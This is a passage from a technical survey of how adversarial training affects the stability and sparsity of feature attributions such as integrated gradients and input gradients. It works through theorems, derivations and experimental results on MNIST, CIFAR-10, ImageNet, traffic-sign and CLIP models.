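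The equivalence can fail when the loss is not convex. For example, the probability that a logistic model assigns to the wrong label is a non-convex loss. For a misclassified example with a margin of −1 and $\varepsilon\|w\|_1 = 0.3$, an adversary can raise this loss by at most 0.0548. A perturbation in the opposite direction lowers it by 0.0629, and the penalty includes the full size of that change. Training with the penalty would then partly discourage changes that help the model.

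The same proof also works under an $\ell_2$ budget, with $\|w\|_2$ in place of $\|w\|_1$, because one perturbation can again maximise both $\sum_i|w_i\Delta_i|$ and $t$. The sparsity result doesn't carry over to an $\ell_2$ budget, because it depends on the corners of the $\ell_1$ norm.

The penalty does need a weight of exactly 1. With a weight of $\lambda$, the objective becomes

$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{natural loss} + \lambda\cdot\text{adversarial loss}$$

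so a weight of one half amounts to averaging the natural and adversarial losses. A weight above 1 subtracts some of the natural loss.

### Replacing the model's output with its loss

Chalasani and colleagues originally define stability by the largest $\|\mathrm{IG}^F(x',u) - \mathrm{IG}^F(x,u)\|_1$ within the budget, which compares two attributions of the model's output $F$ with the same fixed baseline $u$. The theorem's penalty replaces the output with the loss, and the difference between two attributions with the single attribution between $x$ and $x'$. Chalasani and colleagues justify the first replacement by saying that it does not change the essence of the definition, since both functions depend on $w\cdot x$, and the second by saying that the two quantities are intuitively not too different.

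How much the first replacement matters depends on $F$. Let $p$ be the probability that a logistic model gives to the correct label. In absolute terms, the logistic loss changes with the score at the rate $1-p$, and the probability changes at the rate $p(1-p)$. For a correctly classified example, $p$ is between 0.5 and 1, so the two rates differ by at most a factor of two. For an example with $p = 0.01$, they differ by a factor of 100, so a change that barely affects the probability has a large effect on the penalty.

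The match is worse when the attribution explains the raw score, as many saliency maps do (Bhusal and colleagues, for example, explain the logit of the predicted class). In the two-feature example, the score's attributions can change by 0.3 at every input, however confident the model is, but the penalty falls from 0.0619 at a margin of 1.5 to 0.0023 at a margin of 5. The penalty therefore does little to discourage unstable explanations of confident, correct predictions, which are probably most of a good model's predictions.

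### Replacing the fixed baseline

For the second replacement, let $h(w\cdot x)$ be whichever function the attribution explains, and let $m(x,u)$ be the slope of the chord of $h$ between the scores of $u$ and $x$. The closed form is then $\mathrm{IG}(x,u) = m(x,u)\,(x-u)\odot w$. Subtracting the attribution at $x$ from the one at $x'$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{IG}(x',u)-\mathrm{IG}(x,u) = m(x',u)\,(x'-x)\odot w \;+\; \big[m(x',u)-m(x,u)\big]\,(x-u)\odot w$$

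whereas the substitute is

$$\mathrm{IG}(x',x) = m(x',x)\,(x'-x)\odot w$$

If $h$ is linear, every chord has the same slope, so the second term vanishes, the first equals the substitute, and the replacement is exact. If $h$ is curved, the first term has a different slope from the substitute, and the second term, $(x-u)\odot w$ times the change in chord slope, remains. By completeness, the original difference and the substitute both sum to the change in $h$. The discrepancy between them therefore sums to zero, so it moves credit between features without changing the total.

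The next table returns to the example and compares the three quantities, with $u = (0,0)$ as the fixed baseline.

| Perturbed input | Substitute, for the loss | Change from fixed baseline, for the loss | Change from fixed baseline, for the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.6) | 0.0619 | 0.0619 | 0.0490 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.0570 | 0.0767 | 0.0544 |
| (1.1, 0.6) | 0.0525 | 0.0716 | 0.0517 |
| (1.1, 0.4) | 0.0484 | 0.0484 | 0.0406 |

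"Not too different" is a fair description of the values here, but the perturbation that changes the attributions most is no longer the one that raises the loss most. Lowering both features, which adversarial training never does, changes the attributions more than the adversarial example does.

A more distant baseline makes the gap much larger. The baseline $(-10,-20)$ has a score of zero, as $(0,0)$ does, so the loss attributions have the same total as before. But when the input changes from $x$ to $(0.9, 0.6)$, they change by −0.60 for the first feature and 0.66 for the second. The norm of this change is 1.26, about 20 times the substitute. The chord slope changes by only 0.03 with either baseline, but here that change multiplies the vector $(22, -20.5)$ instead of $(2, -0.5)$. As long as the baseline's score stays the same, the extra term grows in proportion to the distance.

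Such a baseline is artificial with two features. With 784 pixels, something similar could happen at ordinary pixel values, because hundreds of positive and negative terms $w_i(x_i-u_i)$ can nearly cancel in the score while their absolute values still have a large sum.

### A bound on the original quantity

The two terms above give an upper bound on the original quantity. Let $M_1$ be the largest absolute slope of $h$, $M_2$ its largest absolute second derivative, and $R = \|x-u\|_\infty$ the largest difference between the input and the baseline in any one feature.

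1. The vector $(x'-x)\odot w$ has an $\ell_1$ norm of at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and no chord is steeper than $M_1$. The first term therefore contributes at most $M_1\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1$.
2. The vector $(x-u)\odot w$ has an $\ell_1$ norm of at most $R\,\|w\|_1$.
3. A chord slope is the average of $h'$ over the scores between $u$ and $x$. When $x$ moves to $x'$, the score a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line moves by $\alpha\,w\cdot(x'-x)$. The average of $\alpha$ is one half, so the chord slope changes by at most $\tfrac12 M_2\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1$.

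Combining these gives

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\mathrm{IG}(x',u)-\mathrm{IG}(x,u)\big\|_1 \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1\Big(M_1 + \tfrac12 M_2\,R\,\|w\|_1\Big)$$

For the probability in the example, $M_1 = 0.25$ and $M_2 \approx 0.096$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, the bound is 0.118, about twice the largest value in the table. With the distant baseline, the bound is 0.96, and the perturbation to $(0.9, 0.6)$ already causes a change of 0.49.

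Bhusal and colleagues derive a bound of the same form in Euclidean norms and call its dependence on the distance to the baseline benign. That seems too generous, because with the distant baseline, the term containing this distance accounts for more than 90% of the bound of 0.96 and for most of the actual change.

A small $\|w\|_1$ limits both terms, the first in proportion to the norm and the second in proportion to its square. Adversarial training penalises this norm, so it partly controls the original quantity. But the norm can grow without limit if the model classifies every training example correctly under attack.

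Multiplying the example's weights by ten, to $w = (20,-10)$, lowers the adversarial loss from 0.2633 to about 0.000006, and the penalty falls with it. The attributions are now almost perfectly stable by the theorem's measure, but with the baseline $(0,0)$ they change more than before. Perturbing $x$ to $x' = (0.9, 0.6)$ changes the probability's attributions by 0.167, compared with 0.049 before, and the score's attributions by 3, compared with 0.3. The probability is close to 1 at both inputs, so both sets of probability attributions sum to about 0.5, the rise from the baseline. The first feature's share of that rise goes from 4/3 at $x$ to 3/2 at $x'$, and the second feature's share goes from −1/3 to −1/2.

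Chalasani and colleagues conclude from their theorem that adversarial training of these models produces stable explanations. This is true when stability is measured by the penalty, but under their original definition it needs a further condition, such as weight decay or early stopping to keep the weights small.

### Networks with hidden layers

One direction of the theorem holds for any network for which IG satisfies completeness. The $\ell_1$ norm of the loss attributions is then at least as large as the rise in loss, so the natural loss plus the penalty is at least as large as the adversarial loss. Training that makes this sum small therefore also limits the adversarial loss. The 2020 paper *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* uses completeness in a similar way and describes its attribution penalty for deep networks as an extension of the adversarial objective.

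The other direction fails with a single hidden layer. Two ReLUs are enough to compute

$$r(s) = \max(0, s+0.005) - \max(0, s-0.005) - 0.005, \qquad s = x_1+x_2-1$$

which has a slope of 1 for $s$ between −0.005 and 0.005 and is flat elsewhere. With hinge loss and the label $-1$, the loss near the input $(0.5, 0.5)$ is $1 + r(s)$. An adversary with a budget of 0.1 can raise it by at most 0.005, so adversarial training has little reason to change anything here. But suppose the first feature rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 0.1. Then $s$ stays at zero, both partial derivatives stay at 1, and the attributions are 0.1 and −0.1. Their norm is 0.2, which is 40 times the largest possible rise in loss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of adversarial training: it allows large attributions as long as they cancel in the sum.

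The upper bound extends to deeper networks if the gradient changes smoothly. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) identifies a class of functions for which IG is guaranteed to be Lipschitz in the input, meaning that the attribution changes by at most a constant times the change in the input, and a common class for which it is not. If no partial derivative exceeds $M$ in absolute value, and each changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the argument used for the one-layer bound shows that the attribution of feature $i$ changes by at most $M + \tfrac12 K|x_i-u_i|$ per unit of distance. A ReLU network generally has no finite $K$ because of its kinks.

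*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) also assumes a Lipschitz model and Lipschitz gradients. It splits the change in its own variant of IG into two parts: a change in the model's response, which a faithful attribution should reflect, and a further change caused by how the method weights the features. These bounds apply to a network however it was trained. Turning them into a stability theorem for adversarial training would require a proof that such training lowers $M$ and $K$, but its objective directly limits only the rise in loss.

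## Sparsity measured in deep networks

The sparsity theorems cover only one-layer networks, so experiments are needed to determine whether adversarial training also makes a deep network's attributions sparser. Chalasani and colleagues ran the first such test. They trained deep image classifiers on three datasets and logistic regression models on two tabular datasets, and measured how much adversarial training raised the Gini index of the attributions compared with natural training.

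### Five datasets and three kinds of model

MNIST and Fashion-MNIST both consist of 28 × 28 greyscale images in ten classes, showing digits in MNIST and clothes and shoes in Fashion-MNIST. For both, Chalasani and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. For CIFAR-10 they used a wide residual network, a much deeper design in which blocks of layers add their output to their input. Mądry and colleagues had used both architectures in their robustness experiments. The tabular tasks are to distinguish edible from inedible mushrooms (Mushroom) and to detect spam among 4,601 emails, each described by 57 numbers (Spambase).

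The experiments compared three types of model on each dataset: one trained naturally, one trained naturally with an $\ell_1$ penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the weights, and one trained against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary with budget $\varepsilon$. For logistic regression, the adversary used the exact worst perturbation. For the deep networks, it used projected gradient descent (PGD) from a random start, with more steps for larger budgets. At the budgets in the table below, it took 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST, 20 steps of size 0.01 on Fashion-MNIST, and two steps of size 1 on CIFAR-10.

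The attributions explain the model's predicted probability for the true class. Chalasani and colleagues computed them with integrated gradients (IG). For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they also used DeepSHAP, whose software did not properly support the CIFAR-10 network. In the table, $dG$ is the average improvement in the Gini index over the naturally trained model, and "loss" is the drop in accuracy on unaltered test data.

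| Dataset | Attribution | Adversarial training | $dG$ | Loss | $\ell_1$ penalty | $dG$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | IG | ε = 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.8% | λ = 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| MNIST | DeepSHAP | ε = 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.8% | λ = 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG | ε = 0.1 | 0.06 | 4.7% | λ = 0.01 | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | DeepSHAP | ε = 0.1 | 0.08 | 4.7% | λ = 0.01 | 0.003 | 3.4% |
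| CIFAR-10 | IG | ε = 1 (of 255) | 0.081 | 0.57% | λ = 0.00001 | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | IG | ε = 0.1 | 0.06 | 2.5% | λ = 0.02 | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | IG | ε = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.9% | λ = 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.1% |

Adversarial training raised the average index on all five datasets. DeepSHAP showed the same gain as IG on MNIST and a slightly larger one on Fashion-MNIST, so the effect is not limited to IG. The table omits DeepSHAP for the two tabular datasets because both methods gave nearly identical indices on them.

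A gain of 0.081 in the Gini index is real but modest. An attribution spread evenly over a share $q$ of the features, with zeros elsewhere, has a Gini index of $1-q$, so the gain is like going from an even spread over 40% of the values to an even spread over 32%. The change looks much more dramatic in the paper's example saliency maps, where whole areas of the image go blank. On MNIST, the raw figure understates the effect because most pixels are black. For a digit with 80% black pixels, an overall gain of 0.06 means a gain of 0.3 among the remaining pixels.

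### Features that drop out altogether

A higher average Gini index could mean that the model ignores some features altogether or that it relies on a different handful for each input. To distinguish these cases on the tabular datasets, Chalasani and colleagues measured feature impact, which they define as a feature's average absolute IG attribution over the whole test set. For a categorical feature such as a mushroom's odour, they add up the averages for all its possible values.

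On the Mushroom dataset, several features that had a significant impact on the naturally trained model had essentially none on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also left far fewer features with a non-negligible impact on the Spambase model. This fits the one-layer theory, in which a weight of zero removes a feature from every explanation. Such sparsity would help a bank explain its loan decisions, because it could tell every applicant that certain entries on the application play no part.

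Feature impact doesn't show that the dropped features were irrelevant. The adversarially trained Mushroom model lost 2.5% in accuracy, which suggests that some of the information it stopped using was useful.

### What the $\ell_1$ penalty achieves in a deep network

For logistic regression, the two methods perform nearly equally. On Mushroom they have the same gain with almost the same loss of accuracy. On Spambase the penalty gains 0.15 and adversarial training gains 0.17, but the penalty loses only a ninth as much accuracy, so it seems to offer the better trade-off. Chalasani and colleagues also plotted accuracy against sparsity on four of the datasets for a range of budgets and penalties. Adversarial training had the better trade-off throughout, though its advantage was smaller on the tabular data than on the images.

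In the deep networks, adversarial training increased the sparsity of IG attributions much more than the penalty did. The gain was 15 times as large on MNIST, about 7 times on Fashion-MNIST and almost 4 times on CIFAR-10. The penalised models lost less accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap somewhat on those datasets. CIFAR-10 is the cleanest comparison because the penalised model was less accurate than the adversarially trained one and its attributions were also less sparse.

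Chalasani and colleagues infer that in deep networks the sparsity of the attributions is not necessarily related to the sparsity of the weights. This is plausible because a convolutional layer, unlike logistic regression, has no separate weight for each feature. It applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so setting one weight to zero changes how the network processes every pixel but doesn't remove any pixels. The comparison shows only that pushing weights towards zero isn't enough to reproduce the attributions of adversarially trained networks. It doesn't establish that those networks have dense weights.

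Pruning experiments also show that a network can lose many weights without its attributions becoming sparser. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) set about a fifth of the individual weights in trained traffic-sign classifiers to zero. The Gini index of the attributions stayed within 0.01 of its value before pruning, for three attribution methods and with or without further training. This is weaker evidence than the $\ell_1$ comparison, because pruning of this kind removes the smallest weights, which matter least.

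### Limits of the 2020 experiments

Chalasani and colleagues write that one can choose a budget with "little or no drop" in accuracy on natural test data. That is a fair description of the results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it is hard to reconcile with the 4.7% drop on Fashion-MNIST.

The small loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is partly due to a small perturbation budget. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the adversary can change each pixel value by only one level out of 255, whereas Mądry and colleagues allowed eight and lost far more accuracy. Most researchers would therefore not call the model with the sparser attributions robust, but a weak adversary seems to be enough for someone who only wants sparser explanations.

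Some of the difference in sparsity on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST could also come from longer training. The adversarially trained networks had 100,000 training steps, whereas the naturally trained ones, with or without the penalty, had 25,000. The CIFAR-10 models all had 70,000 steps, so this confound does not affect that result.

The images are small, at most 32 × 32 pixels, and the table does not show how much the results vary between repeated training runs. The experiments also do not measure stability, even for the logistic regression models.

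### Input gradients in larger networks

The sparsity of an IG attribution depends partly on the image, so the sparsity of the plain input gradient is a better measure of the network itself. Lunk and colleagues (2026) credit Zhang and Zhu (2019) with showing that adversarially trained convolutional networks have sparser saliency maps, which focus more on the shapes and contours of objects. They also report their own measurements in the same paper, whose theory of two-layer networks is covered in the next section.

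Their main experiment uses ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10. They trained it naturally and with a range of $\ell_\infty$ budgets, using five random seeds per setting and a fixed weight decay. As the budget grew, the average $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradients fell, and thresholded sparsity rose at each of several cut-offs. Hoyer sparsity also rose, which shrinking gradients alone cannot cause. The five runs at each setting gave such similar results that the error bars are hardly visible, so chance differences between them can't explain the trend.

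Even networks adversarially trained with the smallest perturbation budgets had sparser gradients than the naturally trained ones, with a clearly lower $\ell_1$ norm, and they classified unaltered images about as well. This supports the CIFAR-10 result of Chalasani and colleagues, with a different architecture, attribution method and sparsity measure.

Lunk and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, whose photographs are far larger than those of CIFAR-10. They measured naturally and adversarially trained ResNet50 networks that Salman and colleagues had released in 2020. Lunk and colleagues also cite a study by Bhusal and colleagues, who used the Gini index and found that adversarial training made saliency maps sparser.

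The third set of networks is closer to the theory. Each has a single hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and is trained on 10,000 images to tell frogs from ships, two of the CIFAR-10 classes. The adversary's budget was about 15 levels out of 255. The table lists the average Hoyer sparsity of the input gradients. The last column gives the share of the 3,072 input values that a gradient with the same score would cover if it were spread evenly over them and zero elsewhere.

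| Training | Hoyer sparsity | Equivalent even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, with or without weight decay | about 0.12 | 78% |
| Adversarial | 0.20 | 65% |
| Total-variation regularisation | 0.22 | 61% |

Total-variation regularisation, the variant of adversarial training that the theorem covers, raised sparsity slightly more than standard adversarial training did and made the network about as robust.

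The adversarially trained network's gradients are sparser than the naturally trained network's, but calling them sparse would be misleading. A list of 3,072 independent random numbers from a normal distribution has a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21. By this measure, the adversarially trained network's gradient is no more concentrated than random noise, and the naturally trained network's gradient is less concentrated than noise.

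### Weight decay and the shape of the budget

Any method that makes a network smoother or more robust might make its gradients sparser. Lunk and colleagues tested this with two further experiments on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10.

One experiment varied only the strength of weight decay in naturally trained networks. The Hoyer sparsity of the attributions hardly changed, and the networks did not become more robust. Neither weight decay nor the $\ell_1$ weight penalty tested in the 2020 comparison reproduces the effect of adversarial training on a deep network's attributions.

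In the other experiment, they kept weight decay fixed and gave the adversary an $\ell_2$ budget instead of an $\ell_\infty$ one. This affected accuracy, robustness and the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradients, but the Hoyer sparsity did not rise, and even fell as the budget grew. This is their most informative result because it shows that gradients can become smaller without becoming more concentrated, although the two changes occur together under an $\ell_\infty$ adversary. It also rules out robustness in general as the cause of the increased sparsity.

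The outcome agrees with the one-layer theory, in which an $\ell_2$ budget does not produce sparse weights. Someone who chooses a pretrained robust model for its concise explanations therefore needs to check which kind of adversary it was trained against. The experiment covers only one architecture on one dataset, so repeating it on ImageNet would be useful.

### Near zero, but rarely zero

The input gradients of a deep network, unlike the weights of a one-layer network, seldom seem to become exactly zero. Lunk and colleagues plotted the distribution of gradient magnitudes for two of the ImageNet networks, one trained naturally and one trained adversarially with a budget of 1/255. The adversarially trained network had many more values close to zero, but very few that were exactly zero.

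A metric that counts exact zeros, like the one in the toolkit *xai_evals*, would therefore miss most of the effect. The bank can say that certain features had no influence in a one-layer model, but in a deep network it can only say that their influence was small, and it has to choose a cut-off for "small".

Saliency maps tend to be a poor guide to how sparse a gradient is because of the way researchers draw them. Lunk and colleagues, for example, take the largest absolute gradient among a pixel's three colour channels and then rescale the map to run from 0 to 1. One very large value can then make all the others look dark. The maps still show where the large values lie.

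The theory predicts this effect for the correct class, but it may also occur for other classes. For a photograph of a hummingbird, Lunk and colleagues also computed the gradients of the scores for "goldfish" and "tennis ball". The gradient maps looked like noise after natural training but sparser and more structured after adversarial training. This comparison covers only one image and was judged by eye.

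### Traffic signs, where the effect is missing

Suwal and colleagues looked for the effect in traffic-sign classifiers and mostly did not find it. They used LISA (47 types of American sign) and GTSRB (43 types of German sign). Their adversary used 40 PGD steps. The table shows how the Gini index changes from natural to adversarial training for input gradients, IG and SmoothGrad.

| Network and dataset | Budget | Input gradient | IG | SmoothGrad |
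|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, LISA | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| VGG-16, GTSRB | 0.01 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| ResNet-18, LISA | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

On the American signs, the attributions became slightly less sparse with every method and both networks. On the German signs they became slightly sparser, but by less than half the CIFAR-10 gain in 2020. The tables don't include the spread between training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. Even so, neither sign result resembles the consistent gains in the other experiments.

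Low resolution alone can't explain why adversarial training sometimes fails to make saliency maps sparser, because Chalasani and colleagues found the effect on images of 28 × 28 and 32 × 32 pixels. Suwal and colleagues suggest that image size is the reason, and that the maps become sparser on large datasets such as ImageNet but not on low-resolution images. They cite Chalasani and colleagues for the ImageNet result, but Chalasani and colleagues did not use ImageNet.

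A weak adversary is not an obvious explanation either. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 is about 2.5 levels out of 255, more than the one level that was enough on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18 result also comes from a budget ten times larger. Another possible explanation comes from the one-layer theory, in which adversarial training removes only weak features. A network may have little reason to use such features on traffic signs, because people designed the signs to be easy to tell apart. That might explain why the index would stay the same, but not why it would fall.

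Visual impressions alone can't establish that maps are sparser. At a budget of 0.1, the VGG-16 network's maps for LISA looked sparser to Suwal and colleagues, while accuracy fell from 97% to 93%. But the Gini figures at that budget are for ResNet-18, so they can't be used to check that impression. Pruned networks' maps also looked clearer, but their Gini index barely changed. Suwal and colleagues conclude that the index misses a real improvement. It is at least as likely that the maps look clearer without being any more concentrated, for instance because they follow the outline of a pedestrian.

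### A vision transformer

Apart from the one-hidden-layer models, all the networks so far are convolutional. Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, give some evidence on a transformer in the unusual setting of brain decoding. CLIP learns to match images with captions. Its image encoder, here a large vision transformer, cuts each image into patches, relates them to one another, and outputs a vector of 768 numbers. Bok and colleagues trained a linear decoder to predict this vector from the brain scan of a person looking at the image.

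They compared standard CLIP with two kinds of adversarially fine-tuned encoder. TeCoA trains the encoder to match attacked images with the right text labels. FARE trains it to keep the vector of an attacked image close to the original encoder's vector for the clean image, without using text. Each came in two versions, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

The attributions explain how well the decoder's prediction matches the encoder's vector for the image. Bok and colleagues covered patches of the image, from 3 to 65 pixels wide, recorded how much the match worsened, and added up the results for all patch sizes. Averaged over four people, the Gini index of these maps was 0.234 for standard CLIP, 0.236 and 0.247 for the two TeCoA encoders, and 0.252 and 0.266 for the two FARE encoders. In both pairs, the encoder with the larger budget had the higher value.

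The gains are in the expected direction but tiny, at most about 0.03. Bok and colleagues acknowledge that the overall spread of the maps does not distinguish the models. The attribution method may be part of the reason. Covering a patch 65 pixels wide gives all the pixels near its centre similar scores, so the maps are bound to be smooth. These numbers therefore don't measure the sparsity of the transformer's input gradients, and they are not directly comparable with the results for image classifiers.

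The index also varied widely between images. For one of the four people, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.42 with standard CLIP and from 0.05 to 0.63 with the more strongly trained TeCoA encoder. Some maps became much more concentrated and others less so. The robust encoders' maps also highlighted different places from those of standard CLIP. On average, fewer than a tenth of the pixels in the top 1% of either map were in the top 1% of both, so adversarial training did not just sharpen the standard maps.

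## Why the effect extends to networks with a hidden layer

Training a one-layer network against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary in effect penalises the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights. When the network has a hidden layer and the perturbation budget is small, the training in effect penalises the $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient instead.

### The gradient in place of the weights

Close to an input $x$, a differentiable loss is nearly linear in the perturbation:

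$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x,y)$$

The adversary then faces the same problem as with a linear score, with the loss gradient instead of the weights. The most it can gain is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of that gradient, so under an $\ell_\infty$ budget

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,y) \approx L(x,y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1$$

Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient appears instead.

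The logistic model with weights $(2,-1)$ and input $(1, 0.5)$, used earlier for the stability theorem, illustrates how accurate the formula is. Its loss gradient has an $\ell_1$ norm of 0.547. For a budget of 0.1, the formula predicts a rise in loss of 0.0547, and the true rise is 0.0619. For a budget of 0.01, the prediction is about 1% too low.

The approximation can be much worse in a high-dimensional network. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) bounds its error by $\tfrac12 K\|\delta\|_2^2$, where $K$ limits how fast the loss gradient changes. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation can have a Euclidean length of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so the bound can reach $\tfrac12 K d\,\varepsilon^2$. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, this is about $0.02K$ at $\varepsilon = 1/255$ but $1.5K$ at the more common $\varepsilon =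 8/255$.

Among gradients of the same Euclidean length, the $\ell_1$ penalty favours those that lie along one axis. The gradients $(5,0)$ and $(3,4)$ both have length 5, so an $\ell_2$ adversary with a budget of 0.1 can raise the loss by about 0.5 in either case. With the same budget, an $\ell_\infty$ adversary can raise it by about 0.5 for the first gradient and 0.7 for the second. The difference grows with the number of features. A gradient spread evenly over 3,072 values has an $\ell_1$ norm about 55 times its Euclidean length, while the two are equal for a gradient with a single non-zero entry.

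Training doesn't fix the length of the gradient, though. The score must change enough between the classes. Suppose it must rise by 1 when the input moves by $(0.8, 0.6)$. The gradient with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm that does this is $(0.8, 0.6)$, which uses both features. The one with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm is $(1.25, 0)$, which uses only the feature that moves more. If the input moves by $(1,1)$ instead, then $(1,0)$, $(0.5,0.5)$ and every gradient between them have an $\ell_1$ norm of 1, so the penalty doesn't favor the sparse gradient.

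### Penalising the gradient directly

If adversarial training amounts to a gradient penalty, one could add that penalty to ordinary training instead. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalized the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the loss gradient, an idea they trace to a 1992 paper by Drucker and Le Cun. On three datasets of digits and letters, their networks resisted adversarial examples made to fool other networks, and they found the gradients easier to interpret. But they wanted smooth gradients "with fewer extreme values", which is close to the opposite of sparsity. Their penalty is also the same for the gradients $(5,0)$ and $(3,4)$, so it does not favor the sparser one.

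*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) shows for general norms that, when $\varepsilon$ is small, training on an equal mix of natural and adversarial loss amounts to penalising the dual norm of the loss gradient with weight $\varepsilon/2$. Later work made such penalties practical for large images. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) estimates the penalty from finite differences and reports training robust ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), a vision transformer trained with a gradient penalty on natural images alone was slightly more accurate on clean images than its adversarially trained counterpart. It was also robust, and training it took 60% as much compute.

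These results suggest that the gradient penalty accounts for much of the robustness, but they are not evidence about sparsity. The one direct comparison of saliency maps is less encouraging. Gong and colleagues trained networks both ways, and the maps from the direct penalty lacked the structure that adversarial training produced. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising the penalty. That may be right, or adversarial training may do something beyond the first-order penalty. The comparison rests on only a few example images.

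### Choosing the norm to choose the pattern

Gong and colleagues used the duality in reverse, starting from the pattern they wanted in the gradient and working out which adversary would produce it. Their adversary maximises the loss minus a cost $h(\delta)$ for the perturbation. With the linear approximation, the resulting penalty on the loss gradient $g$ is

$$h^\star(g) = \max_\delta\,\big\{\delta\cdot g - h(\delta)\big\}$$

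which mathematicians call the Fenchel conjugate of $h$. An ordinary budget is the special case where the cost is zero inside the budget and infinite outside it. The table lists the four adversaries they derived.

| What the adversary may do | Penalty on the gradient | Pattern it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ | $\ell_1$ norm | Few pixels |
| Change each patch by up to $\varepsilon$ in Euclidean length | Sum of the patches' Euclidean lengths (group norm) | Few patches |
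| Change each pixel freely up to $\varepsilon_1$, and at a quadratic cost beyond that | $\ell_1$ norm plus squared $\ell_2$ norm (elastic net) | Few pixels, with very large values discouraged |
| Change any pixel at a quadratic cost, lower where human experts do not look | Weighted squared $\ell_2$ norm | Pixels that experts look at |

For example, with two patches of two pixels each, the gradients $(3,4 \mid 0,0)$ and $(3,0 \mid 4,0)$ both have an $\ell_1$ norm of 7. Their group norms are 5 and 7, so the group norm favours keeping the gradient in one patch.

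The tests of the first three use Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with EfficientNet classifiers and a one-step adversary. The attributions are plain gradients of the predicted probability with respect to the input.

| Training | Gini index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.465 | 89.0% |
| $\ell_1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 0.567 | 90.5% |
| $\ell_1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 0.620 | 84.1% |
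| $\ell_1$, $\varepsilon = 0.10$ | 0.655 | 78.9% |
| Group norm, $\varepsilon = 0.10$ | 0.501 | 86.8% |
| Group norm, $\varepsilon = 1.00$ | 0.527 | 83.8% |
| Elastic net, $\varepsilon_1 = \varepsilon_2 = 0.01$ | 0.571 | 87.7% |
| Elastic net, $\varepsilon_1 = \varepsilon_2 = 0.05$ | 0.618 | 84.7% |

At an accuracy of about 84%, the two penalties that contain an $\ell_1$ norm give a Gini index of about 0.62, while the group norm gives 0.53. This ranking is consistent with the theory, since the group norm does not encourage sparsity within patches. (The Gini index does not show whether whole patches dropped out.) The smallest $\ell_1$ budget raised the index by 0.10 without reducing accuracy. Gong and colleagues describe the accuracy losses overall as zero or minor, which is hard to reconcile with the ten-point loss at $\varepsilon = 0.10$.

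Using several attack steps instead of one made the $\ell_1$ maps less sparse. This makes some sense, because one step along the sign of the gradient is the worst perturbation for the linear approximation, while a multi-step adversary can exploit the curvature that the approximation leaves out.

The derivation contains one error. It gives the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as $-p\,\nabla p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, but the loss is $-\ln p$, so its gradient is $-\nabla p/p$. At $p = 0.1$, the penalty on the saliency map should have a weight of $10\varepsilon$, not $0.1\varepsilon$. The two weights are nearly equal for confident correct predictions, where $p$ is close to 1.

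For the fourth adversary, Gong and colleagues used a bird dataset with records of where experts looked. The overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency map and in the experts' gaze map rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. They also moved the important pixels in the direction that lowers the loss, because this worked better. The duality does not cover this step, since it can only discourage reliance on a pixel.

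### From adversarial loss to total variation

The first-order argument compares penalties at a single input. Finding out which function a network learns requires analysing the whole training problem, which an exact reformulation makes possible. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, start from the plain error rate. Under attack, a classifier errs on examples that it already got wrong and on examples that it got right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. If 5% of examples are wrong before the attack and another 12% are classified correctly but lie within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, the adversarial error is 17%. The second share divided by $\varepsilon$, which Bungert and colleagues call a nonlocal perimeter, acts as a measure of the boundary's length, weighted by how much data lies along it.

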